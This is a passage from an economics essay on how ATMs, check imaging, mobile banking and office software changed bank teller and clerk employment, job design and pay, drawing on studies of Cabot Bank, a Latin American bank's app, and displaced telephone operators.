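The break-even condition from the first section provides another test. Here the bank is the buyer, and the elasticity describes how the number of branches it operates responds to the cost of running each one. The result again depends on labor's share of that cost.

Neither Bessen nor Hannan and Hanweck give tellers' share of branch costs, so the condition cannot settle the matter, but it can show what one would have to assume. Staff per branch fell by 35 percent, too large a change for the simple formula, so the table uses an exact version. If staff are a share *s* of a branch's cost, the cost falls to (1 − 0.35*s*) of its old level, and the number of branches is multiplied by (1 − 0.35*s*) to the power −*e*. The shares in the first column are assumptions.

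| Staff share of branch costs | Fall in the cost of a branch | Elasticity that keeps branch jobs level | Elasticity if lower staff costs caused all of the 43% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.5% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 17.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 24.5% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

If staff make up half the cost of a branch, savings alone would explain the 43 percent increase only if banks opened nearly 2 percent more branches for every 1 percent they saved. That is possible, but it assumes that income, population and the law had no effect. It also treats the whole increase as growth in branching, although much of it came from commercial banks replacing savings associations. The closest response that Hannan and Hanweck measured was much weaker. When banks earned 10 percent more on their loans and investments, they had only about 3 percent more urban branches.

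The table also assumes that ATMs cost nothing, but banks had to buy, stock and repair them. Humphrey (1994), in *Delivering Deposit Services*, studied the twenty years in which the number of ATMs grew from 2,000 to 90,000 and concluded that banks had not saved what they expected to by using ATMs in place of offices. Their profits seem to have risen slightly. If ATMs did not save banks much money, they gave banks little reason to open branches.

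One reason may be that people used ATMs for transactions they would not otherwise have made. Banker and Kauffman (1989), in *Quantifying the Business Value of Information Technology*, separated these from transactions that replaced teller work in a model of one large bank in southeastern Pennsylvania. A withdrawal at noon may save a teller some work, but a withdrawal at midnight is an extra service the bank would never have paid a teller to provide. Assuming that every ATM transaction replaced one at the counter therefore overstates the labor saved.

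There appears to be no causal study of how ATMs changed the national number of teller jobs. Such a study would need to compare places that got ATMs at different times for reasons unrelated to how fast their banks were growing. Banker and Kauffman's data come from a single bank, so they cannot show how the whole industry responded. Bessen's explanation is therefore a plausible hypothesis that fits some of the facts. ATMs probably did let branches operate with fewer tellers, and they may have made some small branches worth opening. There is very little evidence that they created enough branches to *raise* the number of tellers.

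### Why customers stopped coming to the counter

The number of bank branches stopped growing around 2009. In the Federal Reserve study *Where's The Bank?*, Adams and Sherlund (2025) count 94,725 branches of banks and savings institutions in 2014 and 76,742 in 2024, a fall of 19 percent, or 23 percent from the peak of about 99,500. Banks opened more branches than they closed in every year from 2000 until the financial crisis, and since then they have closed more than they opened. Credit unions kept about 20,000 branches throughout.

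The turning point in bank branch numbers around 2009 is not in dispute, but counts vary with the source and the period. *The demise of branch banking* (Keil and Ongena, 2024) puts the peak at 90,783 in 2009. The Philadelphia Fed's *U.S. Bank Branch Closures and Banking Deserts* reports a decline of only 5.6 percent between 2019 and 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the steeper falls in other sources unless it covers more kinds of institution.

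Customers had fewer reasons to visit a branch. Americans were writing far fewer checks, and they could deposit the ones they received by photographing them with a phone, since the bank could collect the money using the image. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) traces this service to Check 21, the law that had earlier ended most check packing in the back office.

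Adams and Sherlund cite surveys by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, that record how households' habits changed:

| Households' main way of using their bank account | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 33.3% | 15.1% |
| Mobile banking | 5.5% | 48.3% |
| Online banking | 33.2% | 19.8% |
| ATM | 24.4% | 13.8% |

Customers moved to their phones from every other channel, including ATMs. Many people still go to the counter occasionally. In 2023, 67.9 percent of households had used a teller, down from 78.8 percent in 2013. The share who used *only* tellers fell much further, from 17.5 percent to 3.6 percent. These are the customers a bank would lose by closing a branch, so closing one has become much less risky.

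Banks have closed branches fastest where customers readily move their money when interest rates change. A branch earns money by taking deposits at a low rate, which the bank invests at a higher one, and this works best with customers who don't shop around. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, found that in recent years banks closed each year about 5 percent of the branches with the most rate-sensitive customers, compared with less than 2 percent of those with the least sensitive. The gap was smaller before the financial crisis. Rate-sensitive customers tend to be younger and better educated, and they also took up mobile banking first, so their branches lose both visitors and low-rate deposits.

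Using cell phone location data, Narayanan and colleagues found that branch visits fell steeply between 2019 and 2021, as the pandemic hit, especially in areas with financially sophisticated residents. Banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition's *Bank Branch Closures Slow, But Shifting Demographics Cloud the Picture* reports a net loss of about 200 branches a month through much of 2021 and 2022. The rate has since dropped to about 50 a month.

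Branch closures account for roughly half of the lost teller jobs, and the other half were lost at branches that stayed open. The number of bank and credit union branches fell from roughly 119,500 at the peak to 96,700 in 2024. Dividing the employer survey's teller counts for 2011 and 2025 by these totals gives about 4.6 tellers per branch near the peak and 3.4 more recently. If the number per branch had not changed, closures would have cut teller jobs by about 19 percent, compared with the actual 39 percent.

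Fewer visits would also produce that result, since a quiet branch needs fewer tellers. But machines inside the branch contributed too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects "enhanced ATMs" to do more of tellers' remaining work, such as issuing debit cards and detecting counterfeit bills. The first ATMs took over the same kind of task, but this time there are no new branches to employ the tellers they displace.

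### Was it the iPhone?

David Oks, a researcher at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026) that teller jobs survived the ATM because it replaced tasks within the branch. Customers still came in, so banks still needed people there, and those people could sell. The smartphone made the visit itself unnecessary, so tellers also lost the tasks that ATMs had left them. The essay opens with an interview in which Vice President J. D. Vance said that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. Oks argues that the ATM, which seems to support this view, is only half the story.

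In the first section's formula, this is the loss of counter transactions that happens regardless of price, so a bank cannot win the work back by making branches cheaper. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge highlighted Oks's example of Bank of America, which closed 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. *Vanguard Chief Economist* (Schickling 2026), an article by the investment company's chief economist, uses the same division and places AI in its "ATM phase" for now.

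Oks's numbers are correct. They come from the full-time series, which fell 51 percent, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. By 2025 the series had risen to 183,000, 45 percent below its 2010 level.

The timing is a more serious problem for Oks's phone argument. The iPhone came out in 2007, but in 2013 only 5.5 percent of households banked mainly by phone, and fewer than a quarter used mobile banking at all. By that year full-time tellers had already fallen from 342,000 to 265,000, almost half of the whole decline up to 2025. In the employer survey, about a quarter of the decline had happened by May 2011. The financial crisis, the recession and online banking on home computers better explain these early losses. Oks's argument still works if it depends on fewer branch visits rather than on phones specifically, since customers who pay bills on a laptop don't need to go to the bank either.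 The phone fits the losses after 2013 much better.

Bank mergers are another possible cause of the decline. When two banks with branches on the same street merge, the new bank usually closes one. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, in *The Great Consolidation of Banks and Acceleration of Branch Closures Across America*, attributes closures mainly to mergers and the shift to mobile and online banking. Adams and Sherlund's findings on distance are consistent with this. Although 19 percent of branches closed over the decade, the average distance to the nearest branch rose by only 0.02 to 0.28 miles, depending on population density, so banks were mostly closing branches with others nearby.

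Mergers cannot explain why the decline began when it did. The number of banks has been falling since the 1980s, from nearly 18,000 in 1984 to fewer than 5,000 in 2021, but the number of branches rose for the first 25 years of that period. Merged banks evidently found uses for their extra branches while customers still visited them. Mergers probably determined which branches closed more than how many. Some areas may also have had too many branches. In its outlook for 2010 to 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected branch growth to slow, partly because certain areas had "an abundance of banks".

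Low interest rates are harder to dismiss as a cause. After the financial crisis, rates stayed near zero for years, so banks earned very little by investing the deposits their branches collected. Hannan and Hanweck's estimate implies that if banks' returns on their loans and investments fell by half, there would be about 20 percent fewer urban branches and 7 percent fewer rural ones. This extrapolates well beyond the changes in their 1988 to 2004 data, but 20 percent is close to the whole decline in branches since the peak.

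The rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 provides a partial test of this explanation. Branch closures slowed sharply afterwards, as it predicts, although banks may also have run out of branches that the pandemic had emptied. But banks still lost a net 584 branches between 2024 and 2025, when deposits were worth much more to them than in 2015. If low rates had been the main cause, banks should have started to reopen branches by now.

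## Who decides what work is left for people after a machine arrives?

Teller counts show how many jobs banks kept, but not what work those jobs involved. Someone at the bank decides whether to give each clerk one or several of the tasks a machine leaves, whom to train, and what to reward. Researchers who studied these decisions inside banks found that similar technology could lead to quite different jobs. They learned much less about displacement, because the two banks with the best figures did not lay anyone off.

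The most detailed case is Cabot Bank's 1994 switch to check imaging. Autor and colleagues began their study in April 1998 with the vice president in charge of the bank's two check departments. Over the next 15 months they conducted 25 interviews with clerks, supervisors and managers, and watched about ten hours of work in each department. The managers supplied the staffing and pay figures. The researchers had no independent source for these, but the workers' accounts of their pay matched the managers' figures.

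### Cabot's first floor: one job becomes several

The department on the first floor handled ordinary deposits. Until the mid-1990s, a single proof machine operator did nearly all the work on each deposit. A store might send in several hundred checks with a deposit slip and an adding-machine tape. The operator took out the staples and paper clips, turned the checks to face the same way, and keyed in the amount of each one. She then compared the total with the deposit slip. If they differed, she looked for the cause, which could be her own keying error, a mistake by the store or a lost check. Finally she sent the checks to the sorter.

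After 1994, check preparers took out the staples and fed the checks into a sorter, which photographed each one so that software could read the amount. If the software failed, the image went to a fast keyer, who looked only at the figures. If the figures were unclear, a slower keyer looked at the whole check and compared them with the amount in words. The computer then checked the total against the deposit slip, and an "image balancer" tracked down any difference on screen.

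| Job | Workers per million checks | Average hourly pay (1998 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator, 1988 | 67 | $10.03 |
| Check preparer, 1998 | 16 | $9.51 |
| Keyer, 1998 | 15 | $10 plus a bonus |
| Image balancer, 1998 | 22 | $11.00 |
| All three 1998 jobs | 53 | – |

The labor needed per check fell by only 21 percent, even though the software could read more than half of the amounts. Keying was only part of the old job, and the rest was hard to automate. Pulling out staples, for instance, takes no training but is not a routine task. The software also misread some amounts, which were expensive to correct later, so the bank had to balance these errors against the number of legible checks that the software needlessly passed to keyers.

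Autor and colleagues suspect that one person used to do all these tasks because passing paper from desk to desk was costly. Passing images cost almost nothing, so the bank could give each task to a specialist.

Specialization did not lower average pay. Check preparers earned about 5 percent less than proof operators had, and image balancers about 10 percent more. The best keyers earned $13.50 an hour including a bonus, which the bank could now calculate easily because the computer tracked their speed. Average pay, weighted by the number of workers in each job, was $10.27 an hour if keyers earned no bonus and $11.26 if every keyer earned as much as the best. After inflation, that is 2 to 12 percent more than in 1988.

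Most proof operators became image balancers, after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague. The classes began with computer games to get people used to a mouse. The well-paid keying jobs were less secure, because the bank needed fewer keyers per million checks each time the software improved.

### Cabot's second floor: several jobs become one

About 3 percent of checks were exceptions, such as overdrafts and stop-payment orders, and went to a department upstairs. In 1994 the department had 650 clerks, and each clerk who processed exceptions handled only one type. A manager estimated that 424 dealt with overdrafts, 98 with stop payments and 98 with signatures, while 30 moved boxes of checks between the groups.

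A signature clerk took each check for more than $2,000, found the customer's signature card in a file and compared the two. If they didn't match, she filled in a paper form for someone with more authority. A check could pass through three or four levels before it reached a person who could decide.

This arrangement served some customers badly. A customer who was short of money might write several checks and then stop payment on them. One large check could then appear as an overdraft, a stop payment and a signature to verify, and three clerks would each search a box for it. The bank might wrongly charge both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee. If the customer complained at a branch, the branch had no single person upstairs to call.

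The vice president wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". In focus groups, managers asked the clerks what irritated them. The clerks agreed that the bank should divide the work by customer account, so that one person handled every exception on an account. A clerk who saw a stop-payment order could then expect an overdraft notice and prevent a mistaken fee. Each clerk needed 80 hours of training, half of it on the job.

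The bank began this reorganization before the imaging system was ready. By the end of 1995, 530 clerks could do the work that had taken 650, which surprised the managers. A year later, with imaging in place, 470 could do it, each handling about 138 exceptions a day instead of 100. Of the 180 fewer clerks needed, reorganization accounted for 120 and imaging for 60.

The estimate that two-thirds of the gain came from reorganization partly reflects the order of events. If imaging had come first, it would have ended the three separate searches for the same check, and its share would have been larger. The bank also designed the new jobs with imaging in mind, so the reorganization wasn't independent of the technology. Still, the figures show that a bank could save a lot of labor by regrouping tasks before it had any new machines. Managers told the researchers they hadn't tried this in the 1980s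 because they were busy absorbing banks that Cabot had bought.

Pay rose upstairs, but perhaps by less than the usual estimate of 27 percent. That estimate compares average pay of $10.64 an hour before the change with $13.50 in 1998. Autor and colleagues date the earlier figure to 1988 in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, but to 1993 in the journal version. In the journal, $10.64 is also the average for only the 80 percent of staff in the more junior jobs, while $13.50 is the average for the whole department. If the other 20 percent earned 50 percent more, the department's starting average was about $11.70 and the rise was about 15 percent.

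The bank also widened its pay ranges. In one common grade, the top salary rose from about $26,300 to $37,100 after inflation, while the bottom rose only from $17,800 to $18,900. The share of clerks whom the bank classed as working independently, and so exempt from hourly pay rules, rose from 20 to 35 percent. The bank may have done this to avoid paying overtime, but none of the workers mentioned that in what the researchers called "rather frank interviews".

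The new jobs went partly to different people. High school graduates had held almost all of the 180 lost positions. Managers found they could teach computer skills but struggled to teach clerks to understand the whole path of a check. They began asking applicants to describe problems they had solved, which favored people who had been to college, a group the department had not recruited before.

### Why did the two floors end up so different?

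Autor and colleagues point out that the same managers oversaw both departments, so the difference was not simply between good employers and bad ones. They attribute it mainly to how the tasks fit together. Removing staples teaches a clerk nothing that helps with balancing a deposit, but a clerk who has just processed a stop payment knows something useful about the overdraft on the same account. It therefore makes sense to split unrelated tasks among specialists and give related ones to the same person.

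The floors also differed in who designed the jobs. On the first floor, the bank followed a standard template from its equipment supplier, while managers on the second floor consulted the clerks. Customer service was a central aim upstairs but not downstairs, where the rules on returning paper checks also left managers less room to rearrange the work.

Neither outcome was inevitable, since other banks installed imaging and kept their exceptions clerks in narrow jobs. Autor and colleagues expected the market to reward Cabot's choice in the long run, but said it was too early to know. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result, and it rests on two departments of one bank.

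Work on the second floor became more varied and better paid, but the bank needed 28 percent fewer people there to handle the same number of exceptions. On the first floor, where work became more specialized, it needed 21 percent fewer people per check.

### Similar machines in different banks

Comparing the same job at different banks shows more directly how managers' choices affect work. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, by Larry Hunter and three colleagues, makes this comparison using on-site interviews at two American banks between 1997 and 1999. Restructuring and new technology raised the earnings of college-educated workers, while the effect on tellers depended on each bank's strategy. Hunter and his colleagues concluded that technology gives managers an opportunity to reform jobs but does not determine whether they take it.

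Two banks are enough to show that the outcome can vary, but not which outcome is typical. The banks may also have chosen different strategies because they already differed, for example in the customers they served. In that case, strategy would explain only part of the difference between their tellers.

Hunter's other research from the period suggests the same thing. Hunter and Lafkas (2003), in *Opening the Box*, used a 1994–95 survey of customer service representatives in 303 US bank branches. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Information Technology*, the researchers began with two banks that had both computerized the paperwork for opening, closing and changing accounts. They argue that identical technology can have different results, and that wages are often higher where staff take over decisions that managers used to make. A survey from one period cannot show whether making more decisions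 led to higher wages, because banks may also give more decisions to people they already pay well.

Hunter and Patrick Harker also collected two years of data on 200 branches, according to Wharton Magazine's *Retail Banking's Hard Sell*. Only about 10 percent did well on all four goals they examined, which were satisfied customers, higher sales, low costs and moving routine business to ATMs and the phone. At the bank Hunter described, successful branches kept selling and teller work in separate jobs. Salespeople worked on incentive pay, while tellers needed to feel they belonged to the branch. This fits poorly with Bessen's general account, in which tellers took up selling once ATMs handled the cash.

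Hunter thought the best job design depended on how much discretion staff had. Simple, interchangeable jobs could work if staff had little, and specialized jobs could work if they had a lot, but a mismatch did harm. Several banks wanted more sales but had computer systems built for speed. Some had trained employees to keep the line moving, and those employees sometimes could not or would not ask what else a customer might need. Hunter also noted that managers were unusually free to make these decisions because bank workers had no unions.

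Managers' choices affected who got the new jobs as well as what the jobs contained. *Where Do Women's Jobs Come From?* used interviews and observation in four regions to study a large American bank whose restructuring had created new positions. Managers designed the positions with assumptions about whether men or women would fill them, and they presented employees' options and assigned jobs accordingly. Employees responded to these cues, and soon they and the managers treated the result as normal.

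### An app that led to more of the same work

Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm*, studied a Latin American bank with more than 10,000 employees and about 3 million customers. The bank changed its technology first and its staff's targets more than two years later, which makes the effects of the two changes easier to separate than at Cabot. The study is a preliminary draft with some figures missing, so its estimates may change.

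In June 2018 the bank launched a phone app that let customers open accounts and get cards and small loans. The app automated the identity and compliance checks that staff had done by hand, and it reached every branch within four months. Staff helped customers start using it. The bank hoped that account managers, who make most of the sales in a branch, would spend the time they saved on more demanding products.

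The researchers counted every product each worker sold each week. They compared branches that had started using the app with branches that had not, and each branch with its own past. In the main estimate, output per worker rose by about 11 percent on average. The draft and the abstract that Sadun (2026), one of the researchers, presented at a conference in July both report an increase of roughly 20 percent, which is close to the top of the range.

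Most of the extra sales were of simple products to new customers. The draft's tables show sales of complex products, such as mortgages and investments, rising by about 11 percent, roughly half as fast as simple sales, although its text describes them as flat. Complex work therefore probably became a smaller share of what staff did, though they may still have done more of it.

The way the bank scored its staff helps explain why freed time didn't go to the tasks a machine cannot do, which is where many economists would expect it to go. In effect, each sale earned an account manager points according to its type. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a card sale earns one point and takes half an hour, while a business loan earns ten points and takes five hours. Both earn two points an hour. If the app cuts the card sale to 20 minutes, card sales earn three points an hour, and anyone who wants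 a high score should sell more cards. The bank would have to raise the loan to 15 points to restore the balance.

The bank also made simple sales more attractive by paying employees a reward for transactions in the app. The researchers treat the app as a change in technology alone, with performance criteria held constant. But some of the shift toward simple products may have come from the reward, and the study cannot separate its effect from the app's.

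In January 2021 the bank began telling account managers that it would judge them mainly on lending to small and medium-sized businesses. It also let them complete these loans themselves, which only specialists had done before. Unlike selling cards, this work involves finding local firms, getting to know their owners and judging whether they can repay. The bank did not change its pay formulas. By March 2023 the change had reached about 70 percent of branches.

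Business lending then rose, while other complex sales changed little on average. This suggests that staff were responding to the new targets and not just working harder at everything, although simple sales rose too. The increase in business lending was small in absolute terms, at about one extra loan per account manager every four months by a rough conversion of the estimate.

A more serious weakness is how the researchers date the change. They count a branch as changed once an account manager there completes a business loan, so business lending must rise in the first week. The increase lasted for more than a year, which the definition does not guarantee, but branches that made a first loan quickly may also have had the most willing borrowers.

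The abstract also emphasizes that long-serving workers adjusted more slowly and that good managers helped. The tables only partly support the first point. Total sales rose by about 15 percent among newer staff and 7 percent among longer-serving staff, but the two groups increased business lending by nearly the same amount. The estimated benefit of a better manager for business lending is close to zero and statistically indistinguishable from it.

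The main result is consistent with the evidence from Cabot and from Hunter's banks. The technology determined which tasks people no longer had to do, but managers largely decided what people did instead. At Cabot, managers regrouped the tasks. In the Latin American bank, managers also had to change the targets, because staff had good reason to keep doing the work that the old targets rewarded.

### What can a bank without layoffs show about lost jobs?

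Cabot avoided layoffs on its first floor because it had so many more checks to process. It needed 67 workers for a million checks a night in 1988 and 148 workers for 2.8 million in 1998. At the 1988 rate, it would have needed 188 workers for the 1998 volume, so the new system reduced the number needed by about 40.

But much of this growth came from buying other banks, which moved checks to Cabot without creating new ones. The acquired banks presumably had their own check clerks, and any jobs those clerks lost when the work moved would not appear in the department's figures. Cabot's growth is therefore not evidence that cheaper processing creates enough new business to protect clerks.

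Turnover hid the displacement on the second floor. With 30 percent of the 650 clerks leaving each year, or about 195 people, departures alone could cover the 180 positions the bank eliminated over roughly two years. Some of the harm fell on high school graduates whom the bank would otherwise have hired, and who would not appear in a study of its employees.

The Latin American bank had promised to keep its staff, and hiring and departures stayed level after both changes. The study can therefore show how people use the time a machine saves them, but not how many the bank would have kept without the promise. To sell only as much as before, the bank would have needed about 10 percent fewer people after an 11 percent rise in output per worker, and about 17 percent fewer after a 20 percent rise.

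The bank could keep its promise because it found new customers, especially in areas where few people had used it before. This would have been harder for an American bank in 2018, since most households already had accounts and fewer of them came to the counter each year. The promise may also have influenced how staff behaved, since people who know their jobs are safe have less reason to resist an app that does part of their work, but also less reason to learn a harder job before their managers insist.

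## What happened to clerks' pay and careers?

A bank can raise average pay in a department while leaving many clerks worse off. Cabot's exceptions department, for example, paid more after its reorganization but had fewer jobs for high school graduates. Average pay in an occupation can rise because workers get raises or because the lowest-paid ones leave, and it excludes people who no longer have the job. Researchers have learned much more about what the remaining jobs paid and who held them than about what happened to the people who lost theirs.

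### Teller pay compared with everyone else's

The median teller earned $43,030 in May 2025, 16 percent less than the national median of $50,980. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the highest-paid tenth of tellers earned at least $49,680, so more than nine in ten earned less than the median American worker.

The gap was probably wider in the past. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) use census data to give average hourly pay by occupation in 1980 and 2018. The table divides pay in each job by pay for all workers in the same year, which removes the effect of inflation. Autor and Thompson averaged the logarithm of pay, which gives very high earners less weight and makes the figures roughly comparable with medians. For tellers, they report only the average of the two years. The 2025 column uses the Bureau's medians.

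| Pay as a share of pay for all workers | 1980 | 2018 | Average of 1980 and 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers | – | – | 65% | 84% |
| Bookkeepers | 81% | 90% | 85% | 99% |
| All clerical and administrative support | 86% | 80% | 83% | – |

Tellers' pay seems to have gained 19 percentage points relative to other workers' pay, but part of that gain probably comes from switching surveys. Bookkeepers gained 9 points between 2018 and 2025, when the source changes, and the switch may have added a similar amount for tellers. The single figure for tellers also can't show whether their relative pay rose or fell as ATMs spread. Some of the gain may be recent, and a later section covers pay since 2022.

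Hourly pay for clerical workers as a group rose by about 16 percent after inflation between 1980 and 2018, compared with about 26 percent for all workers. Bookkeepers' pay rose by 39 percent, from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, but the number of bookkeepers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million over the same period.

### Why pay can rise while jobs disappear

Bookkeepers' pay did not fall along with their numbers, as one would expect if computers had simply reduced the demand for them. Autor and Thompson explain why by looking at the tasks computers left to people. They call a task "expert" if it requires training or special knowledge. Almost anyone can do the other tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes. Most jobs combine the two kinds, and each worker must be able to do everything in the job that machines do not.

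When a machine takes over a job's simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and the occupation shrinks. When a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so pay falls and the occupation grows. Automating the same kind of routine work can therefore raise pay and reduce employment in one occupation and do the reverse in another.

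Autor and Thompson's main example compares bookkeepers, whom they call accounting clerks, with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over much of the recording and reconciling that bookkeepers did, leaving them with problems that require knowledge of accounting. Computers also took over inventory clerks' price calculations and stock reports, but the remaining work was mostly counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Inventory clerks' real pay fell 13 percent, from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, while their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. *Beyond Job Displacement*, a later essay (Autor and Thompson, 2026), describes bookkeeping as having become more selective and inventory work as "more accessible but less lucrative".

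Two occupations are too few to establish a general rule, especially since other things were changing too. Stores and warehouses, for example, may have needed more stock clerks simply because they were handling more goods. So Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations.

### Measuring expertise by the words in a job description

For the test, Autor and Thompson estimated how much expertise a task takes from the wording of its description in the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles or the 2018 version of its successor, O\*NET. Specialists tend to use words that are rare in everyday English and appear mostly in one field. "Elasticity" is rare and nearly always about economics, while "pernicious" is rare but turns up in writing on many subjects. Autor and Thompson scored each word on both features, averaged the scores for each task, and then averaged the tasks in each occupation.

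They then used a language model to match tasks between the two catalogs by meaning, because the catalogs often describe the same task in different words. Tasks found only in the 1977 catalog counted as removed, and those found only in the 2018 catalog counted as added. For file clerks, the removed tasks included punching data onto cards, and the added ones included entering data into a computer. Removing 13 percent of the tasks, which were simpler than average, raised the job's expertise score by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much occupations typically differ). Adding new tasks, which were even simpler, lowered it by 0.28. By this measure, filing ended up about as skilled as it had been forty years earlier.

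Across all the occupations, a rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation per decade went with pay growth about 1.8 percent higher per decade and employment growth about 5 percent lower. Occupations that gained 10 percent more tasks also had higher pay, by about 3 percent, but they had 14 percent more jobs. So an occupation can gain from new tasks even as harder requirements keep some people out.

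There is wide variation around these averages. Changes in expertise account for only about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth that remain after allowing for the type of occupation and the number of tasks. The measure also has odd failures, such as scoring managers' tasks low because descriptions like "improve efficiency" use ordinary words.

### How well does this explain bank clerks?

The theory fits bookkeepers and the exceptions clerks at Cabot, where fewer jobs remained, but they required more knowledge and paid more. It fits other bank clerks less well.

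In their strongest test, Autor and Thompson estimate what would happen to each occupation if it lost all its routine tasks. They had an AI model classify the tasks and agreed with 89 of the 100 classifications they checked by hand. The estimates predict both rises and falls in pay well. But the model classified every teller task in 1977 as routine, which left no work whose expertise they could calculate, so they had to drop tellers. Tellers did keep some work, including the conversations and selling that banks later emphasized. The 1977 descriptions either left this work out or made it sound routine.

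The same test shows almost no relationship between expertise and employment unless the researchers also exclude four occupations that nearly collapsed. They include telephone operators and a group of office machine operators, the category closest to a bank's check processors. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that these jobs run counter to their model, which assumes that machines always leave some simple work for people. Excluding them is reasonable for studying occupations that survive in some form, but the question for check clerks was whether enough work would survive at all.

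Rising expertise also did little for clerical pay as a whole. Clerical jobs had the largest rise in expertise of the 12 broad occupational groups, yet their pay grew more slowly than average. The general estimates imply that this rise increased clerical pay by about 2 percent and reduced the number of jobs by 6 percent over the 38 years. Clerical work fell from 16 percent of all employment to between 12 and 13 percent over the same period, so most of that decline must have other causes.

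Another, simpler explanation for bookkeepers is that customers may need only so much bookkeeping, so when each bookkeeper can do more, firms hire fewer of them. Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative, but their model rules it out by assuming that demand always grows enough to raise employment when a machine makes workers more productive. As the first section's formula shows, that is a strong assumption for a service in which labor is only part of the cost.

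The estimates also don't show that the same people earned more. Autor and Thompson found signs of both raises for people already in an occupation and changes in who worked there, but could not measure either precisely. Some of the 39 percent increase for bookkeepers could reflect firms replacing a clerk who had a high school diploma with one who had a degree.

### Office software and who gets hired

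Employers started asking for more education and skill. The share of clerical workers with a college degree rose from about 10 percent in 1980 to about 23 percent in 2018, according to Autor and Thompson's figures. But the share of all workers with a degree was also rising, so this alone doesn't show that software was responsible.

*Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022; working paper since 2019) looked more directly at software, using online job advertisements for office and administrative support workers from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When a firm began asking for new software in a job, it also asked for more skill and added tasks that higher-level office staff had usually done. The firms did not remove any of the old duties, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Employers ask more of office and administrative support workers*. The jobs became broader, as they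 had upstairs at Cabot.

Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labor markets. A booming city might buy software and hire graduates at the same time without one causing the other, so they used national adoption to predict each area's software use. Where use was one standard deviation higher, office-support employment was about one percentage point lower, and college graduates in those jobs earned over 3 percent more. If the percentage point refers to a share of all local jobs, the loss is large, roughly one office job in thirteen, because office support makes up only about 13 percent of U.S. employment.

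Other workers in the same areas earned less, whether or not they had degrees. People who would once have taken office jobs may have competed for other work and pushed down pay there, although the study's main results alone do not establish this. Total employment rose, but most of the new jobs went to women with college degrees, so a former clerk without a degree would not have been the most likely person to get one. Forsythe said in comments published by the University of Illinois News Bureau that the growth came in the white-collar jobs that office support staff serve.

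Tellers face a similar barrier to promotion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists loan officer as one of the jobs tellers can move up to, and loan officers' median pay is 78 percent higher than tellers'. But loan officers typically need a bachelor's degree, while tellers typically need only a high school diploma. Tellers can become head tellers without changing occupation, but there are fewer of those posts when banks close branches.

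Forsythe also predicted that broader office jobs would be safer from later automation, because a machine would have to do more tasks to replace a worker. This was a reasonable inference from software that handled one routine task at a time, but it is weaker for generative AI, which can draft a letter, check a form and look up an account in the same piece of work.

### What happened to workers whose jobs went?

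No study appears to have followed tellers or check clerks after machines took over their work. The closest studies cover other bank employees. *The Effect of a Job Loss on the Employment Experience* (Quadagno, Macpherson and Keene, 2001) covers bank officers who had lost their jobs. *Lehman's Lemons* (Fedyk and Hodson) uses the résumés of 14,536 people who worked for the investment bank Lehman Brothers in January 2008, months before it went bankrupt. Lehman's collapse put people out of work for reasons unrelated to automation, and most retail bank clerks have quite different careers from Lehman's employees.

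Telephone operators are a better comparison. Like tellers and check clerks, they were mostly women, many of them young, and turnover was high. In 1920 they connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and over the next two decades AT&T replaced many of them with dial telephones and mechanical switches. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that AT&T's local companies converted at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939.

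One study covered 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dial telephone service by 1940. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment at any one time, but turnover was high. As many as 10 to 15 percent of the women then growing up may therefore have lost the chance of a first job as an operator.

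Women who reached working age after the switch were still as likely to have jobs as women before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages fell much. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, so employers seem to have found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

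Women who were already operators did worse. Because many women changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next. They compared the operators with working women of the same age, marital status and neighborhood, and with operators in cities that had not converted. Ten years later, women who had been operators in the converted cities were less likely to be working, and those who were working were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Older women were especially likely to leave the workforce.

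A government survey in the early 1930s covered 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, including 10 in shops and 8 in offices. The remaining 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a while and then earned less than before.

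Tellers may fare better or worse than telephone operators did. Displacement should be less painful for tellers because banks have cut their jobs gradually, whereas a telephone company replaced most of a city's operators at once. But the generation after the operators found a growing supply of secretarial and typing jobs, and AI can now do much of that kind of work too.

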